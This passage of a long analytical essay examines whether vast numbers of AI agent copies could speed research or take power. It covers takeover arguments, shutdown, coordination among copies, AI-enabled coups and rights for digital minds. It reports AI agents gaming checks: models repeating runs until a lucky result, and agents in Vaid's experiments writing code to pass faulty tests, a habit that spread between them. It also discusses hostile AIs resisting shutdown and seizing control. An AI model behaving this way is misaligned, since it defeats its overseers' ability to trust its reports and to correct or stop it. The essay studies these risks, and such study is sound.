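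Most of these results came from one prompt to one agent rather than from a large team, as Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate this at 1 to 20 million tokens, costing $100 to $1,000. Even if all 4,000 attempts had used 20 million tokens each, the total would have been 80 billion, fewer than the Navier–Stokes proof alone used. At least one result, a 199-page paper on the Riemann zeta function (which describes how prime numbers are spaced), did not come from the standard procedure.

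Three days later, Epoch AI published a much less impressive result. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published, which the models had never seen. Each model could use 3,000 hours of chip time, worth thousands of dollars, for experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, or 35 percent ignoring that it slowed training. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

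Newer models, which had probably seen the human method in their training data, did better but still fell short of it. The difficulty therefore lay partly in carrying out the idea, which took a series of experiments, each depending on the results of the last.

The two results differ partly because OpenAI's model had a long list of problems and Epoch AI's models had only one. OpenAI's model posted nothing on about 91 percent of its list, so it would most likely have failed too if OpenAI had picked a single problem at random. Running one instance on each of thousands of separate problems is close to an ideal use of copies, because no instance has to wait for another and success on any problem counts.

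Tasks also differ in how hard their results are to check. A computer can verify a formal proof, but a training method can be judged only by experiments, whose results vary by chance. Both of Epoch AI's models exploited this by repeating nearly identical training runs until a lucky one made their method look better, so the researchers had to check every claim themselves.

Adding copies would produce more false successes. If 1,000 copies each tested a useless method once, the best result would on average be more than three standard deviations above the true value. Finding out which successes were real would take more experiments and chip time.

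### Advantages over a human team

Copies avoid some of the problems Brooks described. A company that wants ten times as many engineers has to recruit them and have its existing staff spend months training them. An AI developer with spare chips can start the same number of copies in seconds. It can also use its best-performing model for every position, while a growing human team usually has to accept some people less able than its first members.

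The developer can even copy an agent in the middle of a project. Suppose an agent has spent two days learning how a company's billing system works and has identified 50 possible causes of a fault. The operator can copy the agent 50 times, along with its working memory, and have each copy investigate one cause without studying the system again. A human team could also divide up the causes, but 49 people would first have to learn what the original engineer knew.

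Retraining can also pass a lesson to every copy at once, whereas each hospital has to train its own surgeons in a better technique. But a mistaken lesson reaches every copy too, and further shared training may make the copies even more alike.

Sharing through written notes is simpler but doesn't work for very large groups. If every agent writes 500 tokens a day about what it has learned, each member of a team of 100 has 50,000 tokens to read, which is manageable. In a team of a million, each would have 500 million tokens to read every day, hundreds of times what fits in the longest sessions described earlier. Such a team would need agents to summarise and sort the findings, as managers do in a large company, and some details would be lost.

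These advantages make it easier to add workers and keep them informed. They should raise λ wherever human teams lose time to hiring, teaching and secrecy, provided the copies work towards the owner's goals. They don't make a sequential task divisible or help the copies produce ideas the model would never produce.

### When experiments set the pace

Ideas in AI research are worth little until someone tests them. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that AI companies have enough researchers but too few chips for experiments. It quotes a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini models, who guessed that the programme would go perhaps five times faster with ten times as much computing power. If that guess is right, additional chips also have diminishing returns.

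AI researchers would take chips away from those experiments, but a copy can save more computing than it uses if it finds a bug before a large training run starts or designs a smaller experiment that answers the same question. Inference Magazine therefore goes too far when it concludes from the competition for chips that a company should run no copies unless their ideas are better than those of the best human researchers. In Dean's forecast, AI researchers get only a small share of a company's chips, but that share is enough to run a million copies.

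A shortage of chips for experiments still limits how much additional researchers can contribute. Suppose a company's chips can run 20 large experiments at a time and each takes ten days, which allows 730 a year. If a thousand researchers already produce more ideas than the company can test, increasing their number to a million helps only if they choose better experiments. If better choices raise the success rate from 5 percent to 10 percent, progress doubles, although the number of researchers has risen a thousandfold.

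A thousand copies, each with the 3,000 chip-hours allowed in Epoch AI's test, would use 3 million chip-hours, enough to keep about 4,200 chips busy for a month. Mathematics mostly avoids this demand for chips, since testing a proof takes little besides more computation on the proof itself.

Other sciences depend on physical experiments. Inference Magazine considers chip research, robotics and medicine, and expects that the most likely limit will generally be the number of experiments laboratories can run. Cells take days to grow, and a trial measuring five-year survival takes five years, however many researchers work on it. More copies could propose many more drugs to test and analyse the results within minutes, but hospitals would still have to find patients, treat them and follow their health for each trial.

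## The argument from numbers to power

Some writers on AI risk argue that a large enough population of AIs could take control of the world from humanity, even if none of them was more intelligent than a skilled person. Holden Karnofsky set out this argument in the 2022 Cold Takes post that also contains his estimate of several hundred million copies. Earlier writers, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, had mostly imagined an AI far more intelligent than people, which could invent new weapons or outplan every government. Karnofsky takes that possibility seriously but doesn't rely on it. His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

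1. AIs will be able to do whatever a skilled person can do when working remotely at a computer.
2. People will be able to run so many AIs that their numbers rival humanity's.
3. The AIs try to overthrow humanity and coordinate with one another to do it.
4. A skilled population of that size can gain wealth, technology and human allies, although it acts only through computers.
5. It could therefore defeat humanity without being more intelligent than people are.

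He uses "defeat" to mean that the AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly confine everyone. He assumes for the sake of argument that the AIs are hostile and coordinated, and leaves why they might behave this way to other posts.

Karnofsky notes that his starting population of AIs would be more than 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, and more than 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the United States armed forces. He argues that if another planet held as many skilled humans as Earth does, and they set out to bring down our civilisation using only the internet, we would have good reason to worry. He thinks the same is true of AIs without bodies.

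### A country of 50 million geniuses

Amodei makes a similar case through a thought experiment. Suppose a country of 50 million people appears somewhere in about 2027. Its people are all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner or statesman, and they think ten times as fast as people elsewhere. A major state's national security adviser would ask whether the country is hostile, and whether terrorists or a dictator could use its people if they follow orders. Even if the country is peaceful, it might put huge numbers of people elsewhere out of work. Amodei thinks that a competent adviser would probably call it the most serious security threat in a century, and that the country would have a "fairly good shot" at taking over the world if it chose to.

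South Korea has about 50 million people, and its population size does not alarm security advisers. The country in Amodei's thought experiment is alarming because of its people's ability and speed. If they thought ten times as fast as other people and never slept, they would do as much thinking as 2.1 billion full-time employees, even before counting their greater talent. Amodei's case is therefore easier to accept than Karnofsky's, but it gives less support to the idea that numbers alone are enough for power.

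The size of the "country" also affects who would control it. By Li's estimate, all the AI chips made from 2025 through 2027 could run 30 to 170 million frontier agents. Running 50 million agents would take at least 30 percent of those chips, and possibly more than all of them. Several companies would probably own that many chips between them, so control of the "country" might be divided from the start.

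Carl Shulman, then a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave a third version in a June 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He began with the tens of millions of advanced chips produced each year. If AI software were as efficient as the human brain, he estimated, each chip could do the work of 40 or more of the people then working on AI and chips, because it would work day and night with far more skill and training. That workforce of tens of thousands would become the equivalent of hundreds of millions, and technology would advance very quickly.

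In one of Shulman's scenarios, rival governments fear falling behind and let AI systems run more and more of their industry and armed forces. If those systems turned out to be hostile, they could one day stop following orders. People permit this industrial and military buildup and provide the first factories, and a large AI population matters because it speeds the buildup up. Shulman put the chance of a forcible AI takeover at one in four or one in five, but said his answer varied from day to day.

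### Acting without a body

One objection is that an AI can't carry a rifle or repair a power line. Karnofsky answers that AIs could recruit people and operate machines remotely. Amodei adds that they could take control of existing machines, such as self-driving cars, or speed up the development of robots. He also doubts that they would need a physical presence, since people already do a great deal on behalf of others they have never met. An employee of an overseas company, for example, may take instructions by email for years without meeting the sender.

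This shows that AIs could affect the physical world, but not that people would keep obeying them in a conflict. Employees follow emailed instructions because they expect to be paid and believe the employer is legitimate. If they learned that the instructions came from a hostile AI, many would leave, and the government could freeze the money for their wages. Leaders such as Napoleon kept their followers partly through personal presence and a record of victories. An AI might inspire similar loyalty through a screen, but nobody has shown that it could.

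The objection will weaken as people automate more physical work. Where people drive the lorries and run the ports, a hostile AI has to win over many of them. In Shulman's scenario, AI systems already operate the equivalent machinery, so lacking a body hardly matters.

### From work to wealth and technology

In 2022, a critic of Karnofsky's post doubted that several hundred million new AI knowledge workers would be of much use in their first year. A new design for a pump or a medicine earns nothing until someone has built and tested it, obtained regulatory approval and found customers. Meanwhile, competitors would be lobbying against the company that owned the AIs.

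The critic also asked who would manage them, since a manager who suddenly receives a million new staff has to decide what each will do and who will report to whom. A million drones watching over a city all have much the same job, but even a thousand staff at an investment bank have to work in the right order and avoid contradicting one another in front of clients. The critic acknowledged that scientific research might be easier to divide up, that AIs could supervise other AIs, and that companies would have years to prepare.

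At 2021 prices, the 10³⁰ FLOP training run in Karnofsky's calculation would have cost about $10 trillion, a tenth of the world's yearly output. The critic therefore expected governments to pay for much of it and to put the AIs to work on military research, mining and surveillance. Those governments' rivals might have similar AIs within six months to two years. The critic still found an AI takeover plausible, but thought it didn't depend on such large numbers.

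Experience with large engineering projects supports the doubts about speed. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years from initial design to production at scale, and the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* took about ten years to build and fit out. Scientists publish more than a hundred times as many papers a year as they did seventy years ago, but progress has not obviously accelerated, as one would expect if adding researchers brings diminishing returns and experiments limit the pace of research.

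Karnofsky mentions trading in financial markets as one way for AIs to make money. A few excellent traders can do very well, but a hundred million can't all beat the market, because much of what one trader gains another loses. Selling useful services is more promising because it adds to what the economy produces, but the income goes to whoever owns the AIs. An AI population would have to control what it earns to become rich in the sense Karnofsky's argument requires.

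### Machines with an off switch

People own the machines that AIs run on and can turn them off. When an operator cuts the power to a rack of chips, thousands of sessions may end at once. In principle, the owners of the world's data centres could reduce an AI population of 100 million to zero in an afternoon. No government could do anything comparable to a human population without mass killing.

Karnofsky accepts that this would make things harder for hostile AIs, but thinks a large population of them would probably find a way to protect itself from shutdown. Shulman points out that big server farms are easy to identify and that AIs would be most vulnerable early on. He thinks a centralised chip industry is useful mainly because governments can regulate it before anything goes wrong.

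The switch is useful only if someone decides to use it in time. Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but compares the situation to civil wars and revolutions, in which people can quickly go from peace to fighting once they see a chance of success. Officials would also have to agree on what the signs meant. A company that finds a problem can stop its own AIs, but stopping all AIs would require many companies and several governments to act together.

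That decision gets harder as the number of AIs grows. If AIs do 1 percent of a country's office work, switching them off for a month is a nuisance. If they do half of it, including payroll and hospital records, a month's shutdown could do more damage than a severe recession. A government with ambiguous evidence might well wait. People's dependence on the AIs' work would then protect the AIs even if they did nothing to resist.

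Switching off sessions also leaves the weights on disk, and an operator can load them onto chips again within minutes. A lasting reduction in the AI population therefore requires control over the chips. Karnofsky isn't reassured by a world that deliberately runs few human-level AIs, because a small population could quickly become a large one as long as there are plenty of chips that could run them.

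### Which side the AIs are on

If companies and governments all have AIs, most of those AIs might help people against any that turn hostile. Suppose 10 million out of 100 million AIs act against people while the other 90 million work for their owners as intended. Humanity then has a ninefold advantage in AI labour, as well as its own workers, factories and armies. If the number of AIs on each side doubles, the ratio stays the same.

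Karnofsky replies that a balance of power doesn't help if AIs collectively have different goals from humans and are willing to coordinate. In that case, he argues, only the total numbers and resources of AIs and humans matter. But here he repeats the assumption that the AIs are all on one side without giving a reason to expect it.

Amodei argues that AI companies use similar training methods, which could fail in similar ways, and that most of the world's AIs may derive from a few base models. He adds that a small hostile minority could still do great harm with technologies that favour attack over defence. For example, nine guards for each arsonist may not be enough if the guards have to protect every building in a city and an arsonist has to burn down only one.

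In the better outcome Shulman describes, people could remain secure among much more capable AIs without outnumbering them or matching their abilities. Most people today couldn't defend themselves against a trained soldier, let alone an army. They are safe because laws protect them and other people enforce those laws. In the same way, AI lawyers and advisers could keep people safe if they really acted in people's interests.

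### Why large populations have often been weak

Many large populations in history have been weak against smaller ones. The political scientist Michael Beckley discusses China's defeats in the nineteenth-century Opium Wars in *The Power of Nations* (2018). China's economy and military budget were more than twice the size of Britain's. Its army had 800,000 troops, and Britain sent 7,000.

Beckley explains this by the cost of maintaining a large population. A state has to feed its people, keep order among them and guard its borders before it can use anything that is left in a dispute abroad. He calls the remainder net resources, and estimates it by multiplying a country's total output (GDP) by its output per person:

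*net resources ≈ GDP × GDP per person = GDP² ÷ population*

Suppose two countries each produce $1 trillion of goods and services a year, one with 10 million people and the other with 100 million. The smaller country scores ten times as high, because each of its people produces ten times as much. By this measure, Britain scored far higher than China, although its economy was never larger than China's.

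AI copies need chips and electricity, though not schools or pensions. If owners compete by adding copies until another one earns only what it costs to run, as in Hanson's model, the copies can produce an enormous amount but have almost nothing left over, because the surplus goes to their customers and to the owners of scarce chips. Such a population would resemble nineteenth-century China more than Britain. An owner with no competitors could stop adding copies earlier and keep a large surplus, so control over the copies could matter more than their number.

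Population is also an imperfect guide to who wins wars. The American Interest's *What Is Power* (2009) cites a study by Ivan Arreguín-Toft of 196 wars over two centuries. The side with the greater military strength and population won 71 percent of them. When the weaker side avoided conventional battles, usually by fighting as guerrillas, it won almost 64 percent of the time. These figures may understate the advantage of strength because they exclude any cases in which a weak country expected to lose and gave in without a fight.

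Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Shulman, raised a similar point about Vietnam and Afghanistan, where poorer and worse-armed forces outlasted the United States. Shulman answered that American forces could destroy any fixed position in either country, but that legal and ethical limits kept them from suppressing resistance among the population. He thought hostile AIs would have no such limits and could watch everyone at once. If he is right, past guerrilla victories give little reason to think people could outlast hostile AIs, although the AIs would first need to control the territory.

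### Lanchester's square law

Numbers count for most in a gun battle. During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester and M. Osipov, writing in a Russian military journal, independently worked out a simple model of one. Two forces with A and B soldiers shoot at each other with aimed fire. Each soldier in the first force disables α enemies a day, and each soldier in the second disables β:

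*A's losses per day = β × B*

*B's losses per day = α × A*

The first force wins if

*α × A² > β × B²*

The numbers are squared because a larger force both fires more shots and spreads the enemy's shots over more people. If 3,000 soldiers fight 1,000 equally effective ones to the end, the larger force wins with about 2,830 survivors. To fight it to a draw, each of the 1,000 would have to be nine times as effective as each of the 3,000.

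Applied to AI, this law would overstate the importance of numbers, because it describes soldiers who can each disable one opponent at a time and who stay out of action once hit. When an AI session ends, the operator can start another on the same chip, so losing one matters very little. The loss of a power station can end a million sessions at once, and having more of them does not spread the damage. And if a thousand copies are looking for the same flaw in a program, the first to find it makes the others' work unnecessary.

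The law is only a rough guide even for armies. Analysts of modern warfare sometimes use an exponent of 1.5 instead of 2, and in past battles the ratio of forces predicts the winner poorly. Lanchester used an exponent of 1 for hand-to-hand fighting, in which each soldier can face only one opponent. The corresponding exponent for research is λ, from the formula in the previous section. The table gives the advantage in individual quality that outnumbering a rival three to one would offset in each case.

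| Kind of contest | Exponent on numbers | Advantage in quality that triple numbers offset |
|---|---|---|
| Aimed fire, Lanchester's square law | 2 | 9-fold |
| Modern warfare, compromise value | 1.5 | 5.2-fold |
| Hand-to-hand fighting | 1 | 3-fold |
| Research, λ = 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.4-fold |
| Research, λ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.7-fold |

If λ is 0.5, a group of researchers would need to be 81 times as large to match a group whose members are each nine times as productive. Most of what Karnofsky's AIs would do at first, such as research and earning money, is closer to the bottom of the table than to the top. Their numbers would matter more if they later controlled many armed robots, which could be shot at and would take time to replace.

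### Small forces that conquered large societies

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, looked for cases in which a very small force had taken over a large society. In AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), he describes three from the early sixteenth century:

| | Hernán Cortés | Francisco Pizarro | Afonso de Albuquerque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Aztec empire | Inca empire | Strategic ports around the Indian Ocean |
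| Began | 1519 | 1532 | 1506 |
| European soldiers | About 500 at first, 1,000 at the final assault | 168 at first | Usually about 1,000 |
| Main success | Captured the capital in 1521 | Captured the emperor, then the capital | Completed the plan by 1513 |
| Epidemic | Smallpox | Yes, during a civil war | None that explains the result |

Kokotajlo argues that the Europeans' weapons were better but far from unbeatable. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training could have conquered Mexico. In his view, the Europeans were also more skilled in strategy and diplomacy, probably because they, unlike their opponents, had experience of such expeditions. He concludes that an AI with few resources and only modest advantages might take over large parts of the world.

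The most common objection is that Europeans won these wars because of disease. Smallpox and other Eurasian diseases killed much of the population of the Americas, including the Inca emperor and many of his commanders. Europeans conquered most of Africa only in the late nineteenth century, after they had quinine to protect them from malaria, although many African states had weapons no better than those of the Aztecs. Kokotajlo at first cautioned that such conquests may require a period of chaos, but withdrew the caveat after reading three long histories. He points to Afonso, who succeeded without an epidemic and against enemies who sometimes had more cannons than he did. But Afonso wanted ports, which are much easier to take and hold than an empire.

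The cases may also be unrepresentative. When an audience member asked about failed expeditions, Kokotajlo guessed that six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died. Cortés and Pizarro nearly ended the same way.

The most important fact for the argument about numbers is that most of Cortés's soldiers were local allies. By the final assault on the Aztec capital, he had 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors on his side, about 98 percent of his army, against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. A thousand Spaniards led one large coalition against another, and many of their allies had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs. The Spanish later broke their treaties with these allies and took control of the whole region.

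In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes military takeover as a diplomatic process. The invader wins a small battle, gains allies and uses them in the next battle. Shulman refers to the same history and thinks that human factions, each pursuing its own interests, could carry out much of an AI takeover. A small AI population could then be dangerous if it had something valuable to offer one group of people in a conflict with another.

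### What remains if a premise is false

Karnofsky's claim that AIs could win without superior intelligence depends heavily on their numbers. If AIs matched skilled people but only 10,000 of them could run at once, they would have about as many workers as a large company, and large companies don't take over the world. They might still gain power through human allies, but so might any group of 10,000 skilled people.

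If the 10,000 AIs were far more capable than any person, as in Amodei's thought experiment, they might still be dangerous despite their small number. Numbers and ability can partly substitute for each other, as they may have between modern humans and Neanderthals. So an argument for AI takeover doesn't require hundreds of millions of copies, as long as the AIs' combined advantage in numbers and ability is large enough.

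If AIs become as numerous as Karnofsky expects but have no common aim, they would in that respect resemble left-handed people, who make up about a tenth of humanity, or roughly 800 million people. Left-handed people have bodies, property and every kind of skill, and some command armies. By the reasoning about population and resources, they could do terrible damage if they united against everyone else. Nobody prepares for this, because left-handed people have no shared plan and no reason to form one.

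Karnofsky writes that anyone who accepts that AIs could defeat humanity should already be worried, even before asking how AIs might come to want that. The example of left-handed people shows that a large group's ability to do harm is by itself a weak reason for worry. AIs may be different because millions of them can share the same weights and a developer can change them all at once. This difference comes from how people make and control AIs, and it would matter just as much with a thousand copies as with a billion.

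## Whom the copies would act for

A large population forms one side in a contest only if its members act together. Karnofsky's argument assumes the AIs would. They might because they favour one another, because one owner directs them all, or because they have gained legal rights and use them as a group.

### Would copies side with one another?

If training accidentally gave a model an aim of its own, every copy would share that aim, so nobody would need to recruit them. A copy might also be able to predict its partners' behaviour from its own, whereas human conspirators have to worry that a partner will back out or inform on them.

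A public goods game, which economists use to study cooperation, shows how much this could matter. Four players each get 10 points and either keep them or put them into a common pot. The organiser doubles the pot and divides it equally among the four. A player who puts in 10 points gets only 5 of them back, so each player ends with more by keeping them, whatever the others do. But each player ends with 20 points if everyone contributes and only 10 if no one does.

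Now suppose each of the other three makes the same choice as you with probability c. Your expected points are:

*if you contribute: 5 + 15c*

*if you keep: 25 − 15c*

Contributing yields more when c is above two thirds. A completely selfish player who was sure that the others were exact copies would therefore contribute. Some philosophers reject this reasoning because one player's choice doesn't cause the others to choose the same. If copies did reason this way, they could cooperate without communicating.

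Real models did not reliably cooperate when told that they were playing against copies of themselves. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) compared language models that were told this with models that were not, using a repeated public goods game. In the first two studies, being told changed the models' contributions under five or six of nine combinations of instructions. Most models told to be selfish gave more, but most models told to work for the common good gave less. In a third study, with four instances of the same model, Claude Sonnet 4 gave more under every instruction, while GPT-4o showed no significant change. These are older models, and the results come from only one game.

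Outside an experiment, an instance would also have to find out whether it was dealing with a copy of itself. A message that appears to come from a copy could come from a different model, a criminal or the company's own security staff.

More fundamentally, a shared disposition can produce opposing goals. Suppose a landlord and a tenant each use a copy of the same model to negotiate the rent. Both copies have the same weights and the same tendency to serve their client, so one argues for a higher rent and the other for a lower one. Across an AI population, copies have different users, instructions and information. They would act together only if they all put some common aim above their assigned tasks.

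### How cheating spreads among agents

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School tested how one kind of bad behaviour, reward hacking, passes between agents. The paper describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent again for each round it worked. Vaid preregistered the experiments, writing down the design and predictions before running them. About 80 percent of the agents ran on a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

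Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code always failed. The instructions told agents not to write code to fit the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. Honest agents failed the test or reported it, while cheating agents wrote code that returned the wrong answer needed to pass the test. In many of the experiments, agents could also open a record of their teammates' code, with each submission labelled accepted or rejected by an automatic check.

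| Situation (GPT-5.6 Luna) | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Record shows only honest work | 4% |
| Record shows a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| Network of 256 agents, no cheating neighbour | 2% |
| Network of 256 agents, at least one cheating neighbour | 44% |
| New problem in the same conversation, after an empty record | 32% |
| New problem in the same conversation, after seeing an accepted cheat | 70% |

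Agents that rarely cheated alone thus nearly always cheated after seeing a cheat succeed. Vaid offers two explanations, which may both be true. Agents may treat the "accepted" label as permission, and the record also shows them a method that passes the test. When the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, cheating fell from 96 to 68 percent. The label therefore mattered, but most agents copied the method even when its approval had been reversed.

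In the networks, each of the 256 agents could see the code of six neighbours, and Vaid planted one cheater and 64 honest agents among them. The share of the other 191 agents that cheated rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Not all of this came from the planted cheater, whose six neighbours made up only about 3 percent of those 191 agents. Another experiment suggests a further cause, since 14 percent of agents cheated when they saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test.

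These experiments show that a behaviour can spread quickly through a group of copies without anyone planning it, but not that the copies had a common goal. An agent that cheated got its own code accepted, which didn't help the teammate it had imitated. When Vaid made another instance of the same model the reviewer, it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The reviewer had the same weights as the workers but a different job, and it could easily have protected them if copies were inclined to protect one another.

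The habit also depended on what was in each agent's working memory. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39 percent cheated, close to the 32 percent for agents whose predecessors had seen no cheat. On the networks' second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. If the agents had a common goal, it should have carried over to a new task better than the cheating did.

The results vary by model too. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. That may not hold in other settings. Vaid cites a study in which an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

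Instances working for different users would show evidence of a common goal only if they accepted worse results in their own tasks so that other copies could gain, and kept doing so from one task to the next. Vaid's experiments did not test for this.

A group can still do serious damage without a common goal. In a bank run, each customer wants only to save their own money, and together they ruin the bank. If millions of agents read the same records, one successful shortcut could lead to millions of similar violations within hours. The owner could slow this down. In the networks, warnings from honest agents held cheating to 12 percent after three rounds, compared with 30 percent without them. In smaller teams, 20 percent of agents cheated when the warning came before the system had accepted the cheat, compared with 82 percent when the record already showed it as accepted. Vaid therefore recommends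 accepting code only after it passes hidden tests.

### Copies that obey their owner

Copies could also act together because one person or organisation instructs them all. They would not need to be loyal to one another, only to follow orders, which AI companies already try to train models to do.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that such a workforce would remove an old limit on power, which is that rulers need other people's cooperation. Soldiers have to carry out the orders, officials have to collect the taxes and engineers have to keep the electricity on. If enough of them refuse, the ruler falls. In March 1920, right-wing troops seized Berlin, but civil servants refused to work for the new government, a general strike shut down much of the country, and the coup collapsed within days.

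A leader who could replace soldiers and officials with AIs would no longer need their consent. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could openly staff the army and government with AIs that obey only him. The head of an AI company could build a secret loyalty into its systems, which would pass every security test and later follow that person's orders. Or a few insiders could keep the most capable AIs to themselves and use them to plan, persuade, break into computers and design weapons.

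Copying changes the odds that someone refuses to go along with a plot. Suppose a plot needs 1,000 officials, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody does is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Copies of one model are not independent. If training has made the model willing to take part, most of its instances probably will, and adding another thousand barely raises the risk that one of them reports the plot.

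The copies would not obey perfectly. In Vaid's teams, all the agents had the same weights and rules, yet a third cheated in the first round, before they had any teammate's work to imitate, and the rest did not. A would-be dictator with 100,000 agents might find that 1,000 of them refuse. But an operator can end those sessions and start new ones. A human official who refuses can go to a newspaper, but an agent without an outside connection can't warn anyone before its session ends.

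Shared weights could also make refusal much stronger. If a developer trains a model to reject orders to break the constitution, it will carry that training into every office that uses it, and a leader can't get around it by promoting a more obliging colleague. But whoever controls the weights can train the refusal out again. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore recommend checking models for secret loyalties, sharing access to the strongest systems among several institutions, and having governments buy AI for critical work from more than one supplier.

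The argument depends on conditions that today's AIs don't meet. Until robots can replace soldiers and police officers, armed people can still refuse orders. The leader also needs a reliable way to make AIs loyal, and a developer that can't reliably train a model to be honest may not be able to train it to be loyal either. A leader who replaces the army with AIs that turn out to be disloyal will also have removed the people who could have stopped the AIs.

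The required number of copies, by contrast, is fairly small. The United States government employs roughly 2 million civilians and 1.3 million active-duty troops, together about a tenth of even the low end of Li's estimate of frontier agents. If AIs could do those jobs, there would be enough of them, and the danger would depend mostly on who could give the AIs orders.

Because most leading developers rent their chips, more than one company has some control over most of those agents. A developer decides how its model behaves, a cloud company can cut off the hardware, and a customer chooses the task. A coup by any one of them is harder while the others remain independent. But hardware ownership is becoming more concentrated. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, the five largest owners' share of the world's AI compute rose from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025.

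### How the agents would divide among countries

Governments can regulate the data centres on their territory and might take them over in an emergency. The location of the chips therefore gives a rough idea of how many agents each state could command.

Mantell and Stewart report that the United States has received 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022, while China has received about 10 percent, including chips it makes itself. The imbalance seems to be growing. Yam News' *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* (2026), a Taiwanese news article on the same data, reports that the United States acquired 78 percent of new compute in the first half of 2026.

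Before rounding, Li's estimate is 33 to 171 million frontier agents. The table divides them in proportion to compute.

| | Share of compute | Frontier agents | People per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 24–123 million | 3 to 14 |
| China | 10% | 3–17 million | 80 to 420 |
| Rest of the world | 18% | 6–31 million | 200 to 1,100 |

China has about four times as many people as the United States, but by this calculation the United States would have about seven times as many agents as China. Copying could therefore reverse a population advantage that took centuries to build.

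The table is only an illustration. It assumes that chips made from 2025 through 2027 are divided among countries in the same proportions as chips have been since 2022. It also assumes that a unit of compute runs the same number of agents everywhere, that every country uses the same share of its chips for agents, and that each country controls what runs on the chips located there.

The number of agents per unit of compute could differ a great deal. Yam News reports that China has 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only about 10 percent of the computing power, because it relies more on weaker chips. The choice of AI model matters even more. A tenth of Li's 1.9 billion DeepSeek agents is 190 million, more than the highest American figure in the table. If China ran only DeepSeek agents and the United States only frontier ones, China would have more agents, though each would be less capable.

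Agents may also run on chips in one country while working for a firm in another. Epoch AI's report on smuggling notes that current American export rules generally allow Chinese customers to rent computing power in other countries, so some agents on foreign chips work for Chinese firms. Smuggling has also brought more chips into China than the rules allow. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the computing power in China.

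China could narrow the gap by making more of its own chips, but Epoch AI expects the chipmaker Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, that share could drop to around 1 percent by 2028. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Rival companies would run the 24 to 123 million agents in the United States for millions of customers, many of them abroad, so even these agents would not act for the country as an army does. An agent in a Texas data centre might spend the day on a German firm's contracts. The American government could stop that work by ordering the data centre to cut off foreign customers, but making the agent work for the government instead would be much harder. To use all the agents for one purpose, the government would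 have to take control of several companies' models or persuade the companies to cooperate. Either would create the concentrated control that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn about.

### Votes and payments for minds that can be copied

In the third possibility, the copies have claims of their own. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, assume that machines could be conscious, have desires and make their own decisions, and that the interests of such machines could matter morally. If so, it would be wrong to ignore those interests, but applying to them the rules people now use for one another could be disastrous for humans.

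Many people propose a universal basic income as a remedy if AI takes their jobs, but each person's share could shrink if digital minds received it too. Suppose a country of 100 million people has $1 trillion a year to distribute, or $10,000 each. If 900 million digital minds gain the same right, everyone gets $1,000. A person could not live well on that, but a digital mind that costs $500 a year to run could. Paying according to need doesn't solve this. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could keep ten digital minds running for a year. A government that wanted to buy as much life as possible would spend the money on the digital minds, since it would get 120 times as many months of life.

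Elections raise a similar problem. Americans cast about 155 million votes in the 2024 presidential election. If the 24 to 123 million agents in the table could all vote, they might already decide the result. The American share of Li's DeepSeek estimate, almost 1.4 billion, would outnumber the human voters nine to one, and a majority of that size could also rewrite the tax system and property law. The owner of a data centre wouldn't need to run these voters all year, because it could start them on the morning of the election and shut them down that evening.

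Shulman and Bostrom ask what a fair society could do if digital minds deserved equal treatment. They start from the principle that if two beings have the same abilities and the same conscious experience, what they are made of and how they came into existence should not affect their moral status. A law that simply favoured humans would break this principle, and they ask whether it would resemble past doctrines of racial supremacy. Nobody has shown that today's agents are conscious, and Shulman and Bostrom don't propose that these agents should vote.

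They get around this by asking what people would accept for themselves. If anyone could put garden waste into a machine and have a baby every few minutes, governments would surely limit how fast people had children, because otherwise a few careless parents could bankrupt the welfare system. If people could duplicate themselves, constitutions would change so that elections didn't go to whoever could afford the most duplicates. Rules that people would accept for themselves in these cases may also be fair to digital minds.

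They suggest three such rules. Anyone who creates a new mind might first have to post a bond large enough to meet its needs. Governments might issue a limited number of permits. And someone who duplicates themselves might have to share their voting power with the copies.

A bond would protect the welfare budget but do little to protect elections. If a digital mind is cheap to support, the bond is small, and a rich owner could pay it for millions of minds. Permits would limit both problems, but whoever issued them would gain great influence over the future electorate. A country that issued few permits might also fall behind one that issued many.

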